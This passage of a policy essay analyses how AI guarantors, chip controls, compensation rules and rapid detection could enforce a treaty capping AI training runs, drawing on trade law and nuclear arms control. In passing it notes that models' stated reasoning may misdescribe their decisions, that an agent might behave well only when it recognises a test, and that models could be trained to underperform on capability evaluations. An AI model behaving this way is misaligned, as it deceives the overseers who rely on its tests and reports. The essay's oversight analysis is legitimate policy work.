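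A treaty-following agent would check both the goal and the means. If A's leaders ordered a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the agent would refuse. If they asked for the best translation system it could build by the spring, it would accept the task but reject any plan that exceeded the cap, and could suggest a smaller run.

One way to build such an agent is to have it reason through the legal question in writing before it acts. It would identify possible treaty problems, find the relevant provision and consider the plausible readings. It might apply special interpretation rules that A and B wrote themselves, or those in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which start from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. If the text left doubt, the agent could turn to other international law or to the rulings of an arbitration body attached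 to the treaty. It would then estimate how likely the action was to be a breach, and refuse if the probability exceeded an acceptable level.

A and B would have to choose that level carefully. Suppose the treaty limits a "training run" but does not define one, and the agent estimates a 60 percent chance that A's merged model counts as a single run. The agent would refuse to merge the models if the acceptable risk were 10 percent, but would go ahead if it were 70 percent. The level they choose could therefore determine the outcome of many disputed cases, in place of a negotiation or a court.

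A full legal analysis before every action would take a lot of resources. Under the proposal, agents could save it for doubtful cases, much as law-abiding people rarely consult a lawyer. They could also reuse other agents' reasoning about similar questions.

There is some evidence that AI systems can handle the legal work. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written submissions in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law, and the judges gave them average to superior marks, with a few near-perfect scores. The judges found the submissions clear and well organised but weaker in substantive analysis.

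It is less certain that the written reasoning shows how the agent really decided. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked language models to identify rules of customary international law, which come from what states do and accept as legally binding. The models described the correct method and gave plausible answers, but further questioning revealed that they had not followed that method. They had instead drawn on a general search of the literature, including reports by non-profit organisations. Newer models are probably better at legal analysis, but their explanations could still misdescribe how they reached their answers. An agent might also obey the treaty when it recognises a test and behave differently afterwards.

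Even if an agent obeys the treaty perfectly, A has other ways to break it. A's engineers could start the run themselves, or A could use an agent without the treaty training. The proposal focuses on agents that states deploy and leaves aside those of private companies. According to the proposal, A could also pass the work to another department if the treaty covered only some government agents. B would also need proof that A is running the agents B agreed to, and A cannot provide that proof just by publishing the agents' instructions.

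On its own, this method blocks a breach only to the extent that A depends on treaty-following agents. That dependence could become considerable if agents take over much of a state's work. FlexHEG chips could also make it harder for A to switch to an unrestricted agent, because they could be set to run advanced models only with agreed safeguards in place. Engineers working by hand could still do work that a treaty-following agent would refuse, but any cap built into the chips would apply to them too.

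### A night watchman

A guarantor with overwhelming power would not need A's equipment or agents to cooperate. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an online essay by an AI alignment researcher, proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with the narrow job of keeping the peace between states. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's popular term for a state that does little more than protect people from violence and theft, the night-watchman state. The system would be the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China. The essay assumes that developers have largely worked out how to make AI systems do what their designers intend.

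In the essay's main example, the night watchman sees Russia preparing to invade Poland. It warns Russia that the invasion will fail because the night watchman is far more powerful, so the rational response would be to back down. If Russia goes ahead anyway, the night watchman destroys its weapons without injuring anyone. The essay does not explain how, which is a considerable gap because tanks and aircraft usually carry crews. The essay also allows for a weaker version that relies on diplomacy, in case states refuse to give the system the forces it needs.

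The night watchman would also have to prevent or audit any training run that might produce a rival superintelligence. If A's run might produce one, the watchman could warn A, as the chips arrived, that the run would never finish. If A started anyway, the watchman could cut off the electricity or destroy the chips.

Unlike a threat of punishment, the warning deters A by making the attempt look pointless. Suppose again that a successful run is worth 10 to A. If A thinks it has a 1 percent chance of finishing, the attempt is worth only 0.1, and the cost of the electricity may be enough to deter it. A night watchman that A believed might therefore rarely have to use force. But the warning would come while A was still preparing, and the Danube judgment shows that preparation may not yet be a breach, so A and B would have to authorise such early intervention explicitly.

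One commenter on the essay doubts that a superintelligence would add much to what states can already do. States could agree today to launch a nuclear attack on any of them that breaks a certain rule. The commenter thinks they have not made such commitments because they do not know what they want to commit to, and that better technology would not change this. The commenter adds that powerful actors have rarely deferred to impartial judges, even though people with little stake in the outcome could be found.

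A possible reply is that states might accept more if someone impartial carried out the commitment. B's threat to start a nuclear war over a training run is hard to believe, because B would be risking its own destruction over something that had not yet hurt anyone. A threat to destroy a thousand chips is much easier to believe. A might also refuse to let B enforce the commitment, fearing that B would use the monitoring to spy or would invent a breach to damage A's industry. A could reasonably be more willing to accept an enforcer with no such interests. The commenter concedes that impartial enforcement may be "a big deal", but suspects that human institutions could have provided it too and that other reasons held states back.

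The reply is fairly strong for promises, possibly including a training cap, that states want to make but do not trust one another to enforce. It doesn't help when states don't want to make the promise at all. Another commenter doubts that any major state would give up invasion as a last resort, and the essay accepts that China might insist on an exception for Taiwan. With that exception, the night watchman would have no authority to prevent one of the more likely causes of war between its two main sponsors.

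### Rules that a machine can check in advance

To block a prohibited act, a guarantor must recognise it before it is complete. This is feasible if the rule prohibits training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, because a processor can count operations. It is much harder when the harm depends on what someone later does with the result.

Suppose A and B also agree not to use AI to attack each other's computer networks, and A asks a model to search some software for security flaws. A may want to repair the flaws in its own systems or exploit them in B's, but the computation could be the same either way. Aarne and Petrie use this kind of case to argue that malice is usually not a property of the computation. They conclude that probably no ruleset could detect and stop malicious use in general.

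A treaty-following agent has a better chance, since it can ask who owns the software and what the search is for. But A's officials could lie or give the agent only the harmless-looking parts of a larger job. The night watchman could observe more of the world and wait until A's purpose became clear, but by then A might already be inside B's networks, and the guarantor would be limiting the damage instead of preventing the breach.

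Treaty drafters can partly avoid the problem by regulating something easier to check. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips might block the processing of certain dangerous biological data, run only approved models with safeguards, or stop working when too far from a trusted location. A chip cannot easily measure how well A supervises its AI systems, but it could check that A uses an agreed amount of computing power to supervise them.

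Each of these substitutes will miss some harmful acts and stop some harmless ones. Suppose A's chips carry out 10,000 searches for security flaws a year, ten of them to prepare for an attack. A filter that stops 90 percent of the harmful searches and 5 percent of the others would block nine of the ten, along with about 500 lawful searches. A might accept losing those lawful searches to prevent attacks on power grids or hospitals, but probably not to prevent routine espionage.

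The training cap is a substitute for judging how dangerous a model is. Petrie and colleagues consider a more direct rule, under which the chips would test a model at regular intervals during training and stop the training if the model's abilities passed a set limit. However, A could train the model to do badly on the tests, and Petrie and colleagues describe preventing this as a very difficult open problem. Whoever writes the rule must also anticipate technology that its developers do not yet fully understand.

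A capable AI guarantor could instead judge each case as it arose, using knowledge of the outside world that the chips lack. Aarne and Petrie mention a trusted third party that would supply this context, but point out that it would gain significant power, because its opinion would determine which work could go ahead. A and B could also no longer read the rule beforehand to learn what it permitted. As a compromise, Aarne and Petrie suggest that the chips block only the most dangerous kinds of training. Developers of other powerful models would have to share verifiable safety test results, and the states would decide how to respond.

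## The case for allowing breach and requiring compensation

A guarantor that blocks every breach will sometimes force A to keep a promise even when doing so harms A far more than it benefits B. That may be acceptable for a rule that prevents catastrophe. But most treaties deal with matters such as trade, investment and shared facilities, where money can usually cover the losses from a breach. For these treaties, the guarantor could let A break its promise, provided that A compensates B.

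Posner and Sykes (2011) make the general case for this approach in *Efficient Breach of International Law*. They treat a treaty as a contract between states. Governments tend to ignore the harm their policies do to foreigners, who have little say in their politics, and a good treaty makes them take that harm into account. But negotiators cannot foresee every recession, drought or new technology, so keeping some obligations will hurt one state more than it benefits the others. Posner and Sykes argue that breach is then desirable, and that the violator should bear the full cost of the harm to other states but face no further punishment.

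A could instead withdraw from the treaty, but that is wasteful if only one clause out of hundreds has become a burden, or if the burden will pass in a year.

### A numerical example

Suppose the treaty also requires A to reserve some of its computing capacity each year for B's scientists. A drought then cuts A's supply of hydroelectric power. Keeping the promise this year would cost A $100 million in lost production, while B could rent the same capacity elsewhere for $60 million. The guarantor could require compensation of $60 million, threaten a penalty of $120 million, or block the breach unless B agrees to allow it for a price.

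| Rule | Outcome | Cost to A | Effect on B | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation of $60 million | A breaches and pays | $60 million | None | $60 million |
| Penalty of $120 million | A performs | $100 million | None | $100 million |
| Block, lifted for $80 million | B releases A | $80 million | Gains $20 million | $60 million |
| Block, no deal | A performs | $100 million | None | $100 million |

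If A must compensate B for a breach, A breaches because paying is cheaper than performing, and B uses the money to rent its computers elsewhere. The penalty makes A perform, which wastes $40 million. If the guarantor blocks the breach, the two can still negotiate a release, since A would pay up to $100 million for one and B should accept anything above $60 million. At a price of $80 million, each would be $20 million better off than if A performed.

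So if A and B bargain well, compensation and a block that B can lift lead to the same use of the computers. But compensation gives A all of the $40 million saved, while the block lets B demand a share.

The advantage of compensation is that the guarantor doesn't need to know A's costs. It sets the price of a breach at B's loss and lets A decide. If B's loss were $150 million, A would choose to perform, because performing would be cheaper than paying.

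The guarantor must assess B's loss reasonably well. If it puts the $60 million loss at $90 million, A still breaches and B receives a windfall. If it puts the loss at $110 million, A performs and the two states forgo a joint gain of $40 million. Underestimating the loss can be worse. If B really loses $150 million and the guarantor charges A only $60 million, A breaches, and the two states together end up $50 million worse off than if A had performed.

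Posner and Sykes raise the price when violators can hide a breach. If the guarantor catches only one breach in three, it should charge three times the harm, or $180 million here. Otherwise A would expect to pay only $20 million per breach. A breach that A announces needs no increase, so the treaty could charge $60 million for it and somewhat more than $180 million for a concealed one, which would give A a reason to disclose its breaches.

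### When every party has a veto

Bargaining over a release gets much harder as the number of parties grows. Suppose A had promised computing capacity to ten states, each of which would lose $6 million from the breach. The total loss is still $60 million, and A would still save $100 million. If A paid each state $8 million, all eleven would be better off.

But if A needs the consent of all ten, each has a reason to hold out for more. Once nine have accepted $6 million each, A would still benefit from paying the tenth anything up to $46 million. If all ten hold out for $11 million each, the total is $110 million, so A will instead perform at a cost of $100 million, and nobody gains from a release.

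A deal can also fail even if no state is greedy. Suppose each state has a 95 percent chance of agreeing to a fair offer, independently of the others. The chance that ten states all agree is then about 60 percent. The World Trade Organization (WTO) had 153 members when Posner and Sykes wrote. At the same odds, the chance that the other 152 would all agree to one member's offer is about one in 2,400. Posner and Sykes accept that renegotiation can work for a two-party treaty on a narrow subject, but consider it unrealistic for a large treaty covering many subjects.

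### Property rules, liability rules and inalienability

Lawyers usually discuss this choice in terms that come from Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. They start from an entitlement, meaning the interest that the law favours when two people's interests conflict, such as one neighbour's wish to make noise and another's wish for silence. The law can protect an entitlement in three ways:

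- Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts.
- Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy it by paying a value that a court or other public body sets.
- If the entitlement is inalienable, the holder may not sell it, even to a willing buyer.

The same house can have all three kinds of protection. Under a property rule, a private buyer needs the owner's consent. Under a liability rule, the government can take the house for a public project if it pays compensation. Under an inalienability rule, a sale may be invalid if the owner was drunk.

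An AI guarantor could apply any of the three. It could block A's breach unless B consents, let A breach and make it pay, or block the breach even if B consents. The last option makes sense when the deal would hurt outsiders. If A paid B to let it exceed the training cap, other countries would share the danger without having a say. Calabresi and Melamed give a similar reason for forbidding the sale of land to a polluter when the neighbours are too numerous to bargain. They also discuss people who bind themselves against later temptation, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast.

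Calabresi and Melamed's main argument for liability rules is the hold-out problem. They imagine a tract of land with 1,000 owners, each of whom values a parcel at $8,000. The 100,000 residents of a nearby town would pay an average of $100 each to turn it into a park. The park would be worth $10 million and the land only $8 million, but if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000, there will be no park. A liability rule solves this by letting the town take the land at an assessed price.

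But the assessment may be wrong. An owner who asks for $12,000 when the neighbours sold identical parcels for $10,000 may be bluffing or may really value the land that much. The choice between the two rules therefore depends largely on whether bargaining or outside valuation costs more and goes wrong more often.

The trade lawyer Joost Pauwelyn applied these ideas to treaties in a 2006 draft, *How Strongly Should We Protect and Enforce International Law?* The same argument underlies his 2008 book, *Optimal Protection of International Law*. He rejects both the view that states must always perform their treaties, which he associates with Europe, and the view that they may always pay instead, which he associates with the United States.

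Pauwelyn finds that a property rule protects most treaty rights today. The state that holds the right can agree to release the other from its obligation, but a violator cannot buy its way out without that consent. A state that seizes an embassy must normally hand it back, even if it offers the full value of the building. Only a few rights are inalienable, such as those protected by the bans on genocide and slavery, and a treaty that conflicts with these bans is void.

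Posner and Sykes, by contrast, think the rules on reparation are best explained as giving states an implicit option to perform or pay. Pauwelyn's reading is more convincing as a description of current law, because the duty to perform continues after a breach. But A and B could still write an option to pay instead of performing into their treaty.

Pauwelyn also sees reasons to allow breach with compensation in some cases. Besides the problem of hold-outs, he points out that treaties cannot foresee every situation, and that a way out may encourage states to join a treaty and stay in it. His main practical worry is who would set the compensation and make sure states paid it. Legal immunity protects most state property from seizure, and the countermeasures open to victims are limited. He therefore thinks the rights are strong but weakly enforced, and that much of the pressure to comply comes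 from concern about reputation.

### How trade disputes put a price on breach

The WTO's rules are the most developed example of allowing breach in return for compensation, and some are explicitly liability rules. For example, a member that wants to raise a tariff above the level it promised must first try to reach agreement with the affected members. If talks fail, it may raise the tariff anyway, and those members may withdraw concessions of roughly equal value.

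For other breaches, the rules are formally stricter. If B complains about A's trade policy, a panel hears the case, and the loser may appeal. If A loses, it must correct the policy within a "reasonable period". If it doesn't, the two states can negotiate compensation. If they can't agree, B may retaliate, for example by raising tariffs on A's exports. The retaliation must be equivalent to the continuing harm, and if A and B disagree about the amount, arbitrators decide.

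Because of this limit, Posner and Sykes see the WTO as a crude system of efficient breach. Their main example is the European ban on beef from cattle treated with hormones. WTO adjudicators found the ban unlawful, but European governments kept it for years despite retaliation. Posner and Sykes think European officials may well have gained more from the ban than officials in the United States and Canada lost. They cite reports of a settlement that would let Europe keep the ban in exchange for admitting more hormone-free beef. Pauwelyn uses the same dispute to illustrate hold-outs. If Europe had tried to buy an amendment from every WTO member, some could have demanded far more than their exporters were losing.

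Retaliation is a poor substitute for payment, however. Suppose a policy saves A $100 million a year and costs B $60 million. B retaliates with tariffs that cost A $60 million, so A is still $40 million ahead and keeps the policy. But B does not receive the $60 million that A loses. B's consumers pay more for imports, and if B gains nothing overall from the tariffs, it remains $60 million behind. Together the two states are $20 million worse off than if A had complied, even though the arbitrators correctly set the retaliation equal to B's loss. Small countries fare worst, because their tariffs barely affect foreign exporters and mostly hurt their own consumers.

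WTO remedies also don't cover past harm. B may not retaliate for losses suffered before the reasonable period ends, which gives violators what trade lawyers call a "three-year free pass". In the example, B would lose $180 million over those three years and recover none of it.

The price can also be too low because few victims sue. Brewster, in *Posner and Sykes Book Symposium*, notes that American cotton policy affected many producing countries, but only Brazil brought a case. If ten states each lose $6 million and only one sues, the violator faces a price of $6 million for $60 million of harm.

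Since 2019 a losing state has also been able to avoid a final ruling by appealing. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals, and all seven seats are vacant. The WTO's head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, said that when a losing state appeals, the case "goes into the void" (The Jakarta Post, *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform*, 2026). The United States itself appealed in February 2026 against a ruling on its Inflation Reduction Act tax credits (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026).

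On 24 November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the seats on the WTO's Appellate Body. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States refused again. It argues that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Members are discussing reforms, including whether to make panel rulings final.

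Under an interim arrangement that began in 2020, some members, including China, Brazil and the European Union, have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators. By March 2026 the arrangement had 61 members and had resolved two appeals, according to a WTO release in EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The release also reports that in two years there were 22 new WTO cases, panel rulings in five disputes took effect without an appeal, and the parties settled eight other disputes themselves. So the system still works fairly well for states that want a settlement, but a state outside the arrangement that does not want one can appeal and leave the case undecided.

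The WTO's founders had dealt with a similar problem. Under the 1947 trade agreement, members could authorise retaliation only by consensus, so a violator could veto its own punishment. Members authorised retaliation once in almost half a century. The WTO removed that veto, but one member can still block the appointment of the people who hear appeals.

### Objections to a price for breach

Some losses cannot be priced. The extreme case is a catastrophe that leaves nobody to compensate. Calabresi and Melamed discuss a less extreme one, the distress people feel when others sell themselves into slavery. No court could put an acceptable figure on that distress, so the law forbids the sale.

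Many treaty losses are less extreme but still hard to measure. Brewster points out that compensation covers losses an outsider can observe, mainly financial ones, but the efficiency of a breach depends on political gains and losses that each government knows best. If B's leaders had staked an election on the computing programme, $60 million might not come close to compensating them for losing it. If they could veto the breach, they could include that political loss in their price.

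Brewster therefore thinks a property rule may work better than Posner and Sykes suggest, especially because most trade disputes involve only a few complaining states. Her argument is persuasive for a treaty between A and B alone, because B knows its own losses and A has to bargain only with B. The case for compensation is much stronger in a treaty with 150 parties.

Another objection is that rich states could buy their way out of obligations that poor states have to keep. Posner and Sykes answer a related complaint, that retaliation favours the powerful. They argue that a powerful state usually benefits from its treaties with weaker states, which can therefore hurt it by withdrawing. But they admit that the powerful state may deter withdrawal by threatening, for example, to cut foreign aid.

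Direct payment would help here, since B would receive its $60 million even if it had little trade to withhold. But it would not ensure that the treaty binds rich and poor states equally because, as Calabresi and Melamed note, willingness to pay depends partly on wealth. A rich state might pay $60 million to avoid an inconvenience, while a poor one kept the same promise at great hardship because it could not raise the money.

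A may also refuse to pay. International tribunals cannot seize its assets, and if the victim can only retaliate, all the problems of the trade system return. In practice, A may then get away with neither performing nor paying. This objection is serious for existing treaties, but A and B could largely meet it by setting money aside beforehand.

The last objection is that a treaty expresses duties as well as prices. *Pricing Compliance* (Brewster 2013) distinguishes a price, which settles the matter once the violator pays, from a sanction, which punishes conduct that remains wrong. If a treaty provides for compensation, other governments may see a state that breaches and pays as cooperative. Its reputation then suffers less, which weakens the pressure on states to comply.

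Suppose A would gain $80 million from a breach, but the damage to its reputation would cost it $90 million, so A complies. The parties then add compensation of $60 million, and other states treat payment as settling most of the matter, so the reputational cost falls to $10 million. The breach now costs A $70 million, so A goes ahead, and the new remedy has made breach more likely. This is fine if B's loss really is $60 million and B only wanted the money, but not if the figure is too low or the parties wanted A to keep the promise whatever the cost. Brewster adds that remedies harsh enough to remove the whole gain can instead make breach less likely, because they show that the parties regard the duty as mandatory.

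Posner and Sykes reply that international law has no moral force of its own, though the conduct it requires may be right for other reasons. They doubt that reputation matters much for open democracies, since other governments can judge their intentions from their laws and public debates. They also argue that states would agree to less international law if they had to obey it even when doing so was inefficient. This last point is plausible, and Brewster also thinks that negotiators often deliberately put a price on breach to gain flexibility. But it supports pricing only for promises where the parties would accept money instead of performance. States that ban the torture of prisoners presumably do not mean to allow torture in exchange for compensation. A treaty could make the distinction clear by listing the obligations that a state may breach if it pays.

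### What an AI guarantor could add

Pauwelyn asks who would set compensation and make sure that states paid it. A capable AI guarantor could help with both. In the computing example, it could check rental prices and the work that B's scientists had planned, and calculate the compensation within days. It could count losses from the first day of the breach, so A would not escape compensation for the early period. It could also assess the losses of every party, including those that could not afford to bring a case.

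To ensure payment, A and B could pledge assets in advance. Each might deposit $200 million in a third country, give up its legal immunity over the deposit, and instruct the bank to pay on the guarantor's order. If A broke its promise, the guarantor would transfer $60 million to B without A's cooperation.

The deposit has to cover the largest award the guarantor is likely to make. A fund of $200 million would cover a concealed breach priced at a little over $180 million, or three announced breaches at $60 million each. After those three, only $20 million would remain, and A might refuse to top up the fund. The treaty could suspend A's option to breach and pay until A tops it up, and require the guarantor to block further breaches in the meantime. That would work only for obligations whose breach the guarantor can block.

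Deposits would burden poor states more. If a state borrows $200 million at 8 percent to hold bonds that pay 4 percent, it loses $8 million a year even if it never breaches the treaty. The deposit's safety would also depend on the country holding it. A could press that country's government to freeze the account, though A and B could reduce this risk by dividing the deposit among several countries.

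The guarantor could be vulnerable in the same way as the Appellate Body. If every party had to renew the guarantor's mandate or software regularly, A could breach the treaty, refuse the renewal and leave B with a claim that nobody could decide. A and B would need a rule that keeps the guarantor working on existing cases while they argue about its future.

Better technology would not settle every question of value. B would still have a reason to exaggerate its loss, and A to understate it. The guarantor might correct for both and predict the lowest price that B would have accepted, but B would still not have consented to the breach. A deposit of $200 million would also be too small to deter A from a breach that gained it $1 billion, or to compensate B fully for $500 million of harm.

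A capable guarantor would also reduce the need for compensation. Liability rules are useful largely because bargaining among many parties is slow and the parties often bluff. An AI trusted by all ten states in the earlier example could collect their valuations in confidence and propose a payment of $8 million to each. A stubborn state could still refuse, but it would find it harder to pretend the offer was unfair.

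If the guarantor knew A's costs and everyone else's losses, it might not need to set a price for breach. Posner and Sykes note that when states can easily tell efficient breaches from inefficient ones, they can ignore the efficient ones and retaliate heavily against the rest. But a guarantor that did this would be deciding for A and B which of their promises were still worth keeping, which comes close to ruling them. A fixed right to breach and pay leaves that decision to A.

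## The case for detecting violations and responding quickly

The guarantor could leave A able to start a prohibited run but find out early enough to stop it before it hurts anyone. This approach falls between blocking, which keeps A from exceeding the cap, and compensation, which lets A exceed it and pay. The guarantor would have to act quickly, but it would not need a lock on every chip, and nobody would have to decide how much money would compensate for a catastrophe.

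How quick depends on the breakout time, which is the time a state needs to get from the start of a violation to the capability the treaty forbids. The approach works only if

detection time + decision time + response time < breakout time.

Detection time runs from the start of the violation until the guarantor learns of it. If A violates the treaty openly, for example by expelling inspectors, detection time is zero. Decision time covers checking the evidence, hearing A's explanation and choosing what to do. Response time runs from that choice until the response stops the prohibited work. A trade embargo that takes a year to hurt A has a response time of at least a year, even if other states announce it within hours.

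### An example in days

Suppose A has hidden a thousand H100s and starts a run that will reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on day 29. The guarantor has to go through a council of states before it can act.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 | An informant tells the guarantor about the run |
| 17 | A's time to explain runs out |
| 20 | The council approves an inspection |
| 21 | Inspectors enter the site |
| 23 | They confirm that a prohibited run is under way |
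| 25 | The council orders a shutdown |
| 26 | The power goes off |

The five-day deadline for an explanation and the one-day deadline for access come from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The other figures are illustrative. Detection takes 12 days, the decision 13 and the response one, so the guarantor succeeds with three days to spare. If the informant had waited until day 16, A would have finished first.

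The margin also depends on the estimate of A's speed. Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic and better use of the hardware, so each chip is about two and a half times as fast as in this example. At that speed, A would finish in under 12 days, before the informant said anything. A guarantor should therefore plan for the shortest plausible breakout time.

The procedure in the example has no chance of working if the clusters are larger. The next table returns to the slower speed and shows how soon the guarantor must detect a run if everything after detection takes either 14 days or two.

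| Hidden cluster (H100s) | Breakout time | Latest detection, 14-day procedure | Latest detection, 2-day procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | Day 275 | Day 287 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Day 15 | Day 27 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | Too late from the start | 21 hours |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Too late from the start | Too late from the start |

Faster decisions help most in the middle of this range, but even there the benefit is limited. Suppose the guarantor has a 5 percent chance each day of discovering A's thousand chips. With the slow procedure, it has 15 days to find them and succeeds about 54 percent of the time. With the fast procedure, it has 27 days and succeeds 75 percent of the time. Keeping the slow procedure but doubling the daily chance of discovery would raise the success rate to 79 percent. Better detection can therefore help more than faster decisions, but a guarantor with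 only one of these improvements would still miss at least a fifth of the runs.

The parties can also lengthen the breakout time, for example by banning an earlier step. If A needs 20 days to bring its chips together and the treaty prohibits that too, the violation starts 20 days sooner and the breakout time becomes 49 days. The guarantor then has more time to catch the violation, even though A works at the same speed.

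A more drastic option is for states to decommission their AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because it would also end the safe use of existing AI, and because they are optimistic that good verification and a real willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough.

Breakout time also shrinks as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a dangerous model that a thousand chips can train in 29 days now would take them about 10 days next year and three the year after. This is the main reason their draft restricts research as well as training. Without that restriction, a procedure that was fast enough when the parties signed would soon be too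 slow.

### Two plans for the atomic bomb

The same problem was central to the first plans to control nuclear weapons. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, advised the US State Department on what to propose to other countries. It is better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee that received it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the five consultants who wrote it.

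The consultants unanimously rejected the first plan they considered, in which states would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. The work that leads to nuclear power is largely the same as the work that leads to a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. One large uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. The job would be dreary and would consist mostly of looking for bad faith, so good scientists would not want it. An agency that only inspected would also fall behind the science and might not recognise a new kind of factory.

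Barnard and colleagues proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority take over the dangerous activities from states. It would run the uranium mines, the enrichment plants, the reactors that make plutonium and all research on atomic explosives. States could still use radioactive tracers and small research reactors, as well as power reactors whose fuel the authority had treated to make it hard to use in a bomb.

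This would have made the timing condition easier to meet. Any uranium mine outside the authority's control would have been illegal, whatever the uranium was for, so violations would have been detected faster. Breakout would also have been slower, because a state that diverted fuel from a permitted power reactor might have needed two or three years to turn it into a few weapons.

The consultants wanted danger signals to "flash early enough" for other nations to act, but they left the action to those nations. They did not think the authority could defend its plants against the host country, so they proposed spreading the plants among many countries. If one state seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants and could start arming too.

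The financier Bernard Baruch, chosen by President Truman to present the American proposal to the United Nations, thought this was not enough. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the international authority but added punishments, set in advance by the treaty and as immediate and certain as possible. They would apply to a state that possessed a bomb illegally, seized one of the authority's plants or interfered with its work. The United Nations Charter allowed any of the five great powers to veto a punishment, but Baruch demanded that no veto protect a violator of this treaty.

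He told the delegates that "to delay may be to die." A state starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, he argued, but one that seized a working plant might need only 12 months, or much less if it had prepared in secret.

By his own estimate, though, ordinary debate would probably not have delayed a response too long. The seizure of a plant is hard to miss, so the other states might have had most of a year to act. Baruch was right to single out the veto, because it can block a response indefinitely, however long the breakout takes. But even without the legal veto, the Soviet Union would have kept a practical one, because punishing it for a violation could have meant war with a great power.

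Other delegates seem to have recognised this. Many of them privately criticised the clause as "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, which were then all American, according to a diplomatic telegram from Smith (1946). Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working.

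The Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan, as the Nuclear Museum notes in its introduction to Acheson's letter of transmittal, *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The veto clause alone is therefore too simple an explanation for the rejection.

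The draft by Scher and colleagues shares the 1946 report's most useful feature, which is that nobody has to work out A's motives to identify a breach. More than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility are a breach whatever they are computing. But the draft leaves the chips under national control, and an AI data centre is much closer to producing the forbidden result than a nuclear plant was. If A expelled the inspectors from a facility with 100,000 H100s, it could reach the cap in seven hours.

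Spreading the facilities between A and B would also help less against a model that escaped control. If A seized its data centres to gain a military lead, B could use its own to catch up, but they would be no protection if A's model escaped and threatened everyone.

### Iran, North Korea and Iraq

Later nuclear cases help to distinguish failures of prevention, where a state obtains the means to violate a treaty, from failures of detection, where others find out too late, and failures of political will, where they find out in time but do too little. Scher and colleagues discuss several cases as precedents for their draft.

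North Korea is the clearest case of states lacking the will to stop a violation. Other states supplied intelligence about plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, demanded a special inspection. North Korea later withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and tested one in 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, which did not stop the programme. Detection had worked well enough, but nobody was willing to use a response that would have stopped North Korea before the test, and faster inspections would not have changed that.

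Some states were willing to use force when Iraq failed to comply. After the Gulf War of 1991, a United Nations commission oversaw the destruction of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Iraq failed to cooperate with the inspections, and the dispute eventually led to a bombing campaign in 1998. But Iraq had just lost a war and couldn't hit back at the states that bombed it, so its case is weak evidence of how anyone would respond to a violation by the United States or China.

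In Iran's case, other states tried one response after another. Intelligence from foreign governments helped the IAEA uncover undeclared enrichment. The Security Council imposed sanctions several times. In 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for the lifting of most United Nations sanctions. In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined nine days later, partly to disable the enrichment plant at Fordow.

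The 2015 Iran nuclear deal combined prevention and remedy. Limits on a nuclear programme lengthen the time a state would need to produce enough material for a bomb, and the prospect of losing sanctions relief gives the state a reason to keep to the limits. This can work only as long as both sides think the exchange worthwhile. A government willing to accept the consequences can still abandon the limits, and sanctions relief gives little incentive to a government that expects to lose it anyway.

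The sabotage of 2010 evidently delayed the programme at most, since governments were still negotiating over it five years later and bombing it after 15. Because enrichment takes years, even a delay of some months can be useful, as it leaves time to negotiate or try something else. A guarantor facing a 29-day training run would probably not have time for a second attempt.

India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They had no treaty promise to break, so better detection of breaches would not have helped. An AI treaty has the same gap if a third state, C, refuses to sign.

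### A draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence, published their draft in November 2025. It applies the timing condition to AI in more detail than any of the nuclear plans applied it to the bomb.

The draft caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP for new models and caps further training of models that existed before the treaty at 10²³. The public already has copies of many of these older models, so they cannot be recalled, but the lower cap can limit how much anyone improves them. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. A technical body can pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities.

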